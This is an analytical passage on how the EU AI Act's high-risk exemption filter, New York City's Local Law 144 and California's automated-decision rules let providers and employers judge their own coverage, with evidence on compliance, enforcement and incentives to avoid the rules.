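Canadian departments score their own systems and risk little if they get the score wrong. Companies also classify their own products under the EU's AI Act, but much more money depends on the result. If a system has one of the Act's listed uses, its provider can exempt it from high-risk status by recording why one of four grounds applies. The Act's high-risk duties then apply to neither the provider nor the employers, banks and public bodies that use the system. No authority has to approve the exemption beforehand.

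The classification rules for listed systems do not apply yet, so courts have not tested them. The most detailed guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May after the Commission missed a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Consultation on the draft ran until 23 June, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warned that the text might change before adoption. No final version appears to have been published by early December. The guidelines will not bind courts, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence how regulators classify systems.

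### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that EU law requires a third party to assess, or if it is itself such a product.

Article 6(2) covers systems intended for the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The annex names specific uses within each area, so operating in one of them does not by itself make a system high-risk. In employment, it covers systems for recruiting or selecting people and for managing those already at work. CV-sorting software is a common example and appears on the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can add to it.

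Both routes apply only to AI, which the Act defines partly by a system's capacity to infer from its input how to produce an output. A program that applies a manager's rule to reject everyone with less than five years' experience would probably fall outside the Act, though Quebec's law and the Canadian directive can both cover it. An employer could therefore avoid the AI Act by replacing a ranking model with a crude cut-off, which might leave some good applicants worse off.

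### A human reviewer does not change the classification

The European Commission confirms that a recruiter's cursory review of a system's output has no effect on whether the system falls under Annex III. One of its examples is software that checks applicants' backgrounds and rates each applicant as low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews the results, but an employer with many applicants may reject the "high risk" group before anyone opens their files.

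Careful human review does not exempt the vendor either. A tool that ranks applicants for recruiters who are free to override it is high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. It would still be high-risk if every recruiter spent an hour on each file. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the same review that might take an employer outside Article 22 of the GDPR is a condition of complying with the AI Act.

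Human involvement can still be evidence of what task the software performs when a provider claims an exemption. If a recruiter assesses every application and the software then checks her notes for contradictions, that supports the claim that the software only improves finished work. An instruction in the manual to review the software's ranking does not support an exemption, because the software still ranks the applicants. The Commission says a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

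This rules out the argument Uber tried in Amsterdam. The dispute is now about how the provider describes the software's task, because the exemption depends on that description.

### How the filter entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 classed every system intended for a listed use as high-risk. The member states' common position of December 2022 excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 would have made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a regulator, which would have had three months to object.

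Negotiators worked out the present grounds in autumn 2023. That September, more than 115 civil society organisations called for a return to the 2021 approach. They objected that the exception would let developers decide whether their own systems were high-risk. In October, the news site Euractiv reported that Parliament's legal service had also criticised the proposed grounds.

The compromise of December 2023 kept the grounds for exemption but dropped the regulator's three-month review. Providers cannot exempt systems that profile people and must register the systems they do exempt, which offered the critics some reassurance.

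The filter addresses a real problem. Software that schedules job interviews is part of recruitment, so without the filter its provider could face the same requirements as the provider of software that decides who gets an interview.

### The four grounds

A provider needs to meet only one of the four grounds. Colorado's legislators later borrowed some of them. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft.

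| Ground in Article 6(3) | Qualifies | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Confirming with an official register that an applicant holds a professional licence | Marking documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
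| (c) Detecting decision-making patterns or deviations from them | Auditing past hiring decisions with anonymised data | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) Preparatory task | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | Recommending a result in a specific case |

Software is no longer performing a narrow procedural task when it evaluates what it sorts. The European Commission would treat filing visa documents under headings such as "travel itinerary" and marking exact duplicates as narrow procedural tasks. Labelling a document "less useful" goes further, because an official may then never read it.

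Ground (b) applies only if a person has already finished the work and reached a result, and the software does not change anyone's legal or economic position. This complicates quality control, because a check that catches a wrongful refusal is useful only if the refusal then changes. On the Commission's reading, the software may point out the mistake, but a person has to correct it.

Ground (c) allows software more influence. The software may compare a completed assessment with earlier ones, and a person may change the result because of the comparison, but only after "proper" human review. The Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review that also considers what the first assessor considered, so nominal sign-off would not be enough for the exemption. But the provider claims the exemption before the sale, and its customers' staff carry out the review afterwards. The provider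 can therefore describe a thorough review in its manual without knowing whether anyone will perform it.

A preparatory task under ground (d) comes before the assessment and has very little effect on it. Indexing, searching and linking files can qualify, but a recommendation or evaluation of the specific case cannot, even if an official is free to ignore it. The Home Office's defence of its visa tool would fail under this reading, because a risk rating evaluates the case.

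Organising applications is harder to distinguish from selecting among them. The Commission would exempt software that extracts information from CVs into a database that recruiters can search, but it treats as high-risk a sourcing tool that returns a shortlist based on a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience. Yet searching the database for accountants with five years' experience also produces a list that includes some people and leaves out others. If the software recorded "3" where a CV said "5", the search would miss a qualified applicant. A vendor might try to make a high-risk product exempt by replacing its "shortlist" button with a search box.

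The Commission could reply that exceptions to rules protecting fundamental rights must be read narrowly, and that a tool which materially influences decisions cannot qualify, however its buttons are labelled. That is a sensible answer, but it leaves open how much influence is material. The draft also does not always keep the grounds for exemption separate. It describes the CV database as a narrow procedural task but cites the lettered point that covers preparatory tasks.

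### Profiling and mere classification

A system that profiles people cannot be exempted, even if it meets one of the four grounds. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which requires automated processing, personal data and an evaluation of a person. AI always involves automated processing, so a provider only has to check whether its system meets the other two conditions.

A system loses the exemption if it profiles anyone, not only applicants. One of the European Commission's examples is software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It might otherwise have qualified under ground (c), but it loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters. A retrospective audit of anonymised decisions remains exempt, so providers have a reason to remove personal data they do not need.

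Providers also have a reason to describe evaluations as classifications. The Commission accepts that sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because profiling must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement. Recording that an applicant has a law degree is classification, and predicting that she will resign within a year is profiling. Software that labels her "senior" from her past job titles is somewhere in between. The provider can say the software only standardises job titles, while a rejected applicant can say it judged her ability.

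The Commission's hiring examples do not settle what counts as profiling. The Commission treats the background-check software as profiling. But it denies the exemption to software that scores applicants' answers because the scores materially influence the decision, without mentioning profiling. If scoring a named applicant is profiling, as it seems to be under the GDPR's definition, the Commission did not need to rely on the scores' influence. Scoring tools are high-risk on either argument, so the uncertainty matters most for tools like the one that applies the "senior" label, whose influence on the decision is also open to dispute.

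A system can also assess something other than a person. The Commission says customs software does not profile anyone when it estimates whether goods comply with border rules, using details of the shipment and the businesses involved. This distinction is reasonable for a container of machine parts but would be less convincing for a private individual's parcel, as with the Canadian border agency's courier scores.

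### Who checks the provider's answer

A provider that uses the filter must write an assessment before it puts the system on the market. The assessment describes the system's intended purpose, explains why Annex III covers that purpose, identifies the ground for exemption, and explains why the system does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The European Commission encourages organisations that buy AI to check the database, but they do not have to.

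Under Article 80, national market surveillance authorities can evaluate a system that its provider has exempted, require the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and order corrective action. If they find that the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the rules, they can also fine the provider under Article 99. The fine for misclassification depends on motive, which is difficult to prove. A provider with a plausible written assessment can claim an honest mistake, and its main loss may be the cost of complying late.

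The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, signed in July 2026, extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have only recently outgrown small and medium size.

Suppose a vendor of hiring software has 500 employees and a turnover of 100 million euros, and that complying would cost 400,000 euros, the high estimate that Yew and colleagues cite. If an authority catches the vendor, it pays the maximum fine and then has to comply anyway. A vendor that cared only about money would misclassify its software when the chance of this was below

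400,000 ÷ (maximum fine + 400,000)

With a maximum fine of 15 million euros, the threshold is about 2.6%. The 2026 regulation cut this vendor's maximum to 3 million euros, which raises the threshold to about 11.8%. These figures leave out lost customers and the risk of an authority taking the product off the market, either of which could cost more than the fine. Even so, a mid-sized vendor has less to fear than it did before July 2026.

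The chance of detection also depends on whether a member state has an authority to check. The consultant Brinsa (2026) reports in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that in September 2026 the Commission's list of national contacts still showed several member states without a designated authority. They have until December 2027, when the high-risk duties start to apply, to catch up.

A provider can avoid even the written assessment and registration by arguing that Annex III does not cover its system, because those duties apply only to providers that accept that their system has a listed use but claim an exemption. A provider with a weak case for the exemption may do better with this argument. A company that sells recruitment advertising might say that its software promotes the employer's brand and not a particular vacancy, which the Commission agrees is outside the list. Credit software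 that assesses companies is also outside the list, even when it checks an owner who is personally backing the company's loan and could lose a great deal if the company fails.

### Intended purpose and the provider's own words

Because the provider defines a system's intended purpose, an obvious way to avoid high-risk status is to write "not for use in recruitment" in the terms of service.

The European Commission considers a disclaimer insufficient if the provider's examples or marketing promote the use it excludes. A vendor whose website shows a recruiter using its product to rank applicants cannot rely on a contract clause that forbids this. Any limit on use must be clear and consistent across all the provider's materials.

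The same approach applies to general-purpose products. If a provider presents an AI assistant as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The provider of a chatbot that can rank CVs must either consistently exclude hiring or treat the chatbot as high-risk. Most would presumably exclude it, since that requires little more than some editing.

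Employers will probably use such chatbots for hiring anyway. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. An employer that asks a general chatbot to rank 300 applicants could therefore become responsible, probably without realising it, for the risk management and technical documentation of software it did not build and cannot inspect.

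The employer may get little help from the original provider. The provider must normally share documentation and technical access with whoever takes over its role, and the European Union added fines in 2026 for failing to do so. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The new fines make this disclaimer more valuable to providers, even though it does not stop employers from using the product.

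A vendor might also divide its product into parts that look harmless. One module could extract skills from CVs, another compare them with a job description, and a third sort the results into a list. The European Commission would assess the combination as a single system, which would be high-risk if the joint output materially influenced decisions about individuals. A part that could qualify for the exemption by itself would then lose it. Only functions that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to results that materially influence those decisions can keep the exemption.

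The Commission applies the same approach to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. An agent might read applications, write a summary of each, and book interviews with the applicants who seem strongest. The agent has then selected candidates, even though summarising and booking may sound like clerical work.

Assessing the whole system works best when one company sells all the parts. If three vendors each supply a module and the employer connects them, the vendors may not know what each other's software does. The employer is then the natural candidate for provider, though it is the party least likely to have considered whether it is one.

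### What the 2026 regulation changed

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It said this was because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

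In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, whose credit scoring of individuals falls under Annex III, welcomed the postponement.

There is a fair case for not enforcing detailed requirements before anyone has written the standards for meeting them. But the delay rewards companies that did nothing over those that prepared for August 2026, and a company that expects another delay has a reason to keep waiting.

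**The grace period.** Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model if the provider marketed the first one before the duties began to apply. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of its ranking software on 1 December 2027, it can sell 10,000 more the following year without meeting the high-risk requirements.

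Vendors therefore have a reason to make a first sale before the deadline and then avoid changing the design, even if a new version would treat applicants more fairly. The Canadian directive's exemption for older systems has a similar effect. Software companies update their products often, so many will find it hard to leave a design unchanged and will be tempted to call their updates insignificant.

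A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A vendor that relies on the grace period may never have carried out that assessment, so it is unclear what a regulator should compare the update with. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

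In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the duty to register systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules. The EU's data protection authorities opposed this in a joint opinion in January 2026, warning that the change would encourage providers to claim the exemption without good reason. The legislators kept registration, which they called "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the entry providers must submit.

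They deleted two items: a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk, and the member states where it is available. The entry still names the system, its purpose and the ground for exemption. A journalist will be able to see that a vendor calls its product "preparatory", but not why. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but they will have less information for deciding which ones to request. A provider still has to admit in public that its system has a listed use, which is some deterrent, but it no longer has to publish a weak argument for the exemption.

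The legislators thought the old definition of a safety component was so unclear that it risked making too many products high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, performance optimisation or user assistance does not qualify if those purposes are unrelated to safety.

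This gives manufacturers a reason to describe their software as an optimiser. A lift company, for instance, might say that its AI only reduces waiting times by sending lifts to busy floors. But under the regulation, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component, whatever the manufacturer says it is for. The scheduling software would therefore count as one if a fault in it could make a lift move with its doors open.

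Annex III has no equivalent test of what happens when hiring or credit software goes wrong. Such a test makes it harder for providers to exploit their own descriptions of a system's purpose. However, engineers can test what a faulty lift does more easily than they can establish whether a faulty document organiser has kept someone from getting a job.

### Too broad and too narrow

The European Commission's own hiring examples lend some support to industry's complaint that the high-risk category covers too much. A website that ranks self-employed people for consumers who need help with household tasks is high-risk, because the ranking affects who gets work. Software for writing job descriptions is also high-risk if it works out the required skills from a general description of the post, which many managers already use chatbots to do. The Commission has a point that a badly chosen requirement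 can exclude people before they apply, but a small software company might reasonably question whether this justifies the same type of paperwork as a system that rejects applicants.

Civil society's complaint that the filter exempts too much also has support there. Once a system meets one of the four grounds, the provider does not have to assess separately whether it is still risky. The Commission exempts interview-scheduling software as logistical, but the software in the example also handles requests for sign-language interpreters and extra time. A fault in handling these requests could ruin a deaf applicant's interview, and the Act's requirements on testing and data quality would not apply.

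These complaints are compatible because they concern different systems. A definition based on purpose will include some harmless products with a listed purpose and exclude some harmful ones with a modest description. The Commission's examples settle many common cases in advance, much as Canada's scope guide does, but a vendor can also use them as templates for describing its product.

Studies suggest that companies found the high-risk category confusing even before the filter existed. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups, in which the Munich-based initiative appliedAI took part, a third expected their systems to be high-risk, whereas the Commission had estimated 5–15%. In 2023 appliedAI examined 106 AI systems used in companies and classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk. It could not classify the other 40%, and employment was among the areas that caused the most doubt.

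Neither study used a representative sample, and appliedAI works with companies that have an interest in showing that the rules are unclear. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the filter and the Commission's examples would probably settle many of the cases that were unclear in 2023. They also measured uncertainty rather than avoidance. A company that cannot tell whether its system is high-risk may in good faith choose the answer that costs it less, as many employers in the ICO's inquiry seem to have done.

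Better evidence will be available only once the rules apply and providers start to claim exemptions. The EU database should then provide the first official count of exempted systems. It will not include systems that providers place outside Annex III or those that rely on the grace period, so a low count could mean either that few companies use the exemption or that many avoid the rules in these easier ways.

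## New York City's hiring law: employers judging their own coverage

New York City has regulated hiring software since July 2023, while the EU's rules for it do not apply yet. The city's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software only if it has enough influence on a hiring or promotion decision, and each employer judges for itself how much influence its software has. Researchers have tried to measure how employers responded to the law. Very few employers have published the audits it requires of those it covers.

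### From "substantially assist" to three situations

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. It applies only if an employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The New York City Administrative Code (2021) defines the relevant decisions as those that screen candidates for a job or employees for promotion.

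The word "substantially" makes New York's law narrower than Canada's directive, which covers software that merely "assists" judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed it further in April 2023. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's decision.

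The same ranking software can therefore be inside the law at one employer and outside it at another:

| How the employer uses the software's score | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below a cut-off | Yes | The score is the only criterion |
| Score counts for 40%, interview 35%, written test 25% | Yes | The score outweighs each other criterion |
| Score counts for 33%, interview 34%, written test 33% | No | The interview counts for more |
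| Recruiters choose, but a low score cancels their choice | Yes | The score overrules a human |

This definition still covers an employer whose recruiter spends ten seconds confirming each rejection, because the score is the only factor anyone considers. To fall outside the definition, the employer needs a second criterion that counts for at least as much as the score, and the employer sets the weights itself.

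Official weights can also be misleading. In the third row, suppose that nearly all applicants get between 70 and 80 points out of 100 for the interview and the test, while the software's scores range from 10 to 90. The interview can then change an applicant's total by at most 3.4 points and the test by 3.3, but the software can change it by 26.4. The software largely decides who ranks highest, even though its official weight is lower than the interview's. A regulator could argue that "weighted" refers to actual influence, but the rule does not specify this.

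The rule is stricter about early screening. In one of its examples, an employer that uses software to screen CVs and schedule interviews needs an audit even though people make the final hiring decision.

Employers can still dispute whether the software or a person did the screening. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black quotes the lawyer K.C. Halm, who thought that software which leaves only 30 CVs for people to review arguably meets the "solely" test. Another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, said that recruiters often do not read all of the lowest-ranked applications, although employers say they do not blindly trust the scores. If nobody opens those applications, it is hard for an employer to argue that the score is one factor among several.

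The definition also covers a tool only if a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and how much each one counts. As Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work*, this excludes a formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on the draft rule from January 2023. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Software vendors lobbied for narrower definitions. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

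### What a covered employer must do

A covered employer may not use the software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. In one of the rule's examples, the software selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The *impact ratio* for Black applicants is

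43.6 ÷ 51.7 ≈ 0.84

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to keep using software with a ratio of 0.5.

The employer must publish the ratios on the employment section of its website. It must also tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to request an alternative process if one is available, though it does not have to offer one. These duties apply to employers and employment agencies, not the vendors that build the software.

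Employers probably want to avoid the duty to publish audit results more than any other. Poor results give rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case. An employer that considers itself not covered by the law does not have to produce that evidence.

### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job-seeker might, in autumn 2023. The researchers started with employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, then added leading internship providers and employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. They removed employers with no presence near New York and drew a random sample of 391. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

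| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vacancies in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without vacancies there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants. They could also miss audits posted in obscure places, and found two more by emailing employers. But including employers already known to have published audits probably raised the posting rate. Among similar employers chosen without that knowledge, the rate may well have been below 5%.

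In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe a longer search that also found few audits. They spent hundreds of hours looking, and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They contrast this share with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. But such software may only store applications, so the gap does not measure how many companies broke the law.

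### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one. The employer may have no software that the law covers, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be waiting for an auditor, or may have received an audit and kept it private. It may also have complied in a way the researchers could not see, by emailing its notice or posting documents where few people would look.

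The estimated compliance rate depends heavily on how many employers the law covered. Fleischer-Black cites studies suggesting that about 75% of large companies use automated hiring tools. If that was true of the 267 employers with New York vacancies, about 200 of them used one. The 14 that posted audits would represent a compliance rate of 7% if the law covered all 200, but 70% if it covered only 20 because the rest gave the software's output too little weight. The employers' websites don't show which rate is closer.

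A published audit does not prove that the law covers the employer. One employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not cover its software. Others told job-seekers that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, which might be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR but not the New York rule.

Wright and colleagues propose basing coverage on what software is for, so that any system that scores or ranks job-seekers would need an audit however the employer used it. They acknowledge that the existing approach may have the benefit of encouraging employers to rely less on software. That benefit depends on employers changing how they hire, not only how they describe it. Unlike the EU, New York has no register in which employers must record a claimed exemption.

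### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, examined complaint records and made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline. They called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the test calls about hiring software never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

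The auditors also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of those who carried them out, the data they used and how employers published the results. The difference shows that the department's checks were poor, but neither review provides much evidence about avoidance, because both covered only companies that had already published audits.

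The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the department had rarely looked for violations and few complaints reached it. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement.

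The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, the department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

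The city has since taken a tougher approach to enforcement in general. Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) says that Levine has emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies. The department's public guide to the hiring law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentions no change to the 2023 rule, so the department would still have to prove how much weight an employer gave its software.

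### Why employers published so little

Ignorance of the law probably explains little of the silence in Wright's sample. Many of these employers were large recruiters with legal departments, and the draft rules had attracted so much interest that one online hearing crashed. The department also held an information session for employers before enforcement began. Ignorance is more plausible among small businesses, especially because the Comptroller found that the department had done little outreach.

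There is better evidence that employers read the definition and decided it did not cover them. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. They may have had no hiring software, or may not have given it enough weight for the law to apply. Employers with something to hide may also not have answered. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts and concluded that most companies considered their tools exempt.

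Paul White, who audits companies' employment practices, told Fleischer-Black that several clients had put their audits aside after the final rule came out, saying that humans were sufficiently involved in their decisions. These companies had been preparing to comply, so they knew about the law and had software to audit. They apparently stopped because of how the rule was worded.

That still does not make it avoidance, because White reported only that his clients had compared their existing process with the new definition, not that they had changed how they hired. If their recruiters really gave other factors at least as much weight as the software's output, the rule did not cover these companies and they were entitled to stop. The companies were breaking the law if the recruiters nearly always followed the software. White passed on his clients' explanation, which does not establish what their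 recruiters did.

Some companies also discussed no longer using automated tools for New York jobs, according to Kumarasamy, who did not know whether any had stopped. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had. An employer that does this avoids the law's duties, but it also removes the software's influence on the applicants the law protects, though this doesn't help applicants for its jobs elsewhere.

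Other employers seem to have accepted that the law covered them but kept their audit results private. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of covered software and then declined to publish the results, as Wright and colleagues report. Some companies may have thought they had to show the results only to candidates, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the rule's requirement to make them "publicly available".

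The published results fit this account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools, perhaps most, fell below that level. Employers with poor results may have withheld them. But the audits also left out about 20% of the ratios, as the rule allows for very small groups, and some of those might have been low.

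Weak enforcement means that employers take little financial risk by withholding audit results. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at 547,500 dollars a year, although the law does not specify whether fines apply per tool, applicant or vacancy. If an employer had a 1% chance of receiving the maximum fine, its expected fine would be 5,475 dollars a year. A single discrimination case could easily cost more. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay 365,000 dollars to settle a federal age discrimination suit over software that rejected older applicants.

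The interviews give good evidence that employers interpreted the definition in their own favour, and some evidence that they hid audits. They do not document an employer that added a nominal reviewer or adjusted its weights just to escape the law. The evidence is also limited because auditors and lawyers mostly meet companies that seek their help, and auditors earn more if the law covers more software.

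To get better evidence, the department would have to choose at random among employers that have disclosed nothing, watch their software in use, and check how often recruiters open low-ranked applications or depart from the scores. The department has agreed to use demonstrations, but it will mostly investigate employers named in complaints unless Levine also starts looking for unreported violations. Few applicants will know to complain, because an employer that considers itself exempt has no duty under this law to tell them about its software.

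## California, Colorado and the United Kingdom: defining real human involvement

An employer can escape New York City's hiring law by giving its software slightly less weight than the interview, even if its recruiters give each applicant little thought. Under California and UK law, a decision counts as automated unless a human's involvement in it is real. Colorado chose a test based on how strongly software influences the decision, then rewrote it in 2026 before it had applied.

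### California: from "facilitate" to "replace"

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) writes regulations under the state's consumer privacy act, which binds larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. In November 2024 it proposed rules for "automated decisionmaking technology", or ADMT. CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) defined ADMT as technology that uses computation to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", the same words as in a draft that March. Software "substantially facilitated" a decision if its output was a key factor for the human who decided. The rules would have covered a bank even if its loan officer studied every application for an hour, as long as the credit score was a key factor in her decision.

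The final regulations cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Software substantially replaces a decision if the business uses its output to decide "without human involvement" (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Adding a person to the process is not enough by itself, because the regulations count a reviewer's involvement only if the reviewer meets three conditions.

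| The reviewer must | Recruiter with ten seconds per applicant | What a business would have to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Know how to interpret and use the software's output | Passes after some training | Very little, since training is cheap |
| Review and analyse the output and other relevant information | Fails, because she has no time to read the application | Evidence that she read and considered each file |
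| Have the authority to make or change the decision | Passes on paper | Nothing, unless managers punish reversals |

The second condition is the main safeguard against nominal sign-off, but it sets no minimum time, and "other relevant information" can be read loosely. A business could display a short summary of the CV beside the score and say that the recruiter had analysed both. If the same software produced the summary and the score, any mistake it made in reading the CV would appear in both, and the recruiter would have no way to notice it.

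Like the EU regulators' guidelines, the conditions set no minimum rate of disagreement with the software, so a recruiter who opens every file and then always defers to the score is hard to tell apart from a conscientious one who usually agrees with it.

The agency also narrowed the rules to cover only "significant decisions", such as those about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. It dropped insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from that list and excluded advertising. It also dropped separate rules for "extensive profiling" and for training ADMT.

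To prevent avoidance, the definition exempts everyday tools such as spreadsheets only if they do not replace human decision-making. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that businesses cannot escape the rules by configuring exempt tools to make significant decisions alone. A spreadsheet that rejects every applicant below a certain score is therefore covered.

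The agency's board adopted the regulations on 24 July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT rules.

### How much the narrowing saved

When the agency costed its first proposal, it estimated that the privacy act covered 52,326 California businesses. It had no data on how many used ADMT, so CPPA (2024) modelled three scenarios, in which the new rules applied to 25% (13,082 businesses), 50% or all of them. After the changes, the agency estimated that the rules would apply to 10%, or 5,233.

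Staff told the board in May 2025 that the first-year cost of the ADMT rules had fallen by 83%, according to the transcript in CPPA's *Board Meeting* (2025). Replacing "facilitate" with "replace" explains at most part of this fall. Lisa Kim, who presented the figures, said that removing behavioural advertising had led to much of the reduction. In a later statement, the agency credited the new definition and the limit to significant decisions. Nobody estimated the effect of the definition separately, and the agency based the 10% figure on its "knowledge and expertise", not on a survey.

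The estimated ten-year cost of the whole package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, 71% of which is for cybersecurity audits. The ADMT rules account for about $448 million, or roughly $8,600 a year for each of 5,233 businesses.

This average suggests how much a business could save by staying outside the definition. If it pays reviewers 40 dollars an hour, 8,600 dollars buys about 1,290 careful reviews of ten minutes each, or 77,000 approvals clicked through in ten seconds each. A business that makes 1,000 significant decisions a year could therefore review every one carefully, and so fall outside the rules, for less than the average cost of following them. One that makes 50,000 would save money only by faking the review. The calculation is crude because small businesses probably face below-average costs, and because the agency made a separate estimate for the risk assessments that ADMT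 users must also carry out.

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must normally give notice beforehand, let people opt out, and explain the decision on request. The regulations offer a third option, which is to replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human who understands the software, analyses the case and has the authority to change the result. Staff told the board that the requirements for this reviewer mirror those in the definition of human involvement. A business can therefore avoid the ADMT rules entirely by having such a reviewer work on every case before the decision, or avoid only the opt-out by having the reviewer hear appeals afterwards.

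If an appeal takes ten minutes and a click takes ten seconds, hearing appeals takes less staff time than clicking on every case as long as fewer than one person in 60 appeals. A business that chooses appeals still owes notices, explanations and a risk assessment, but it doesn't need to pretend that anyone reviewed the cases that weren't appealed.

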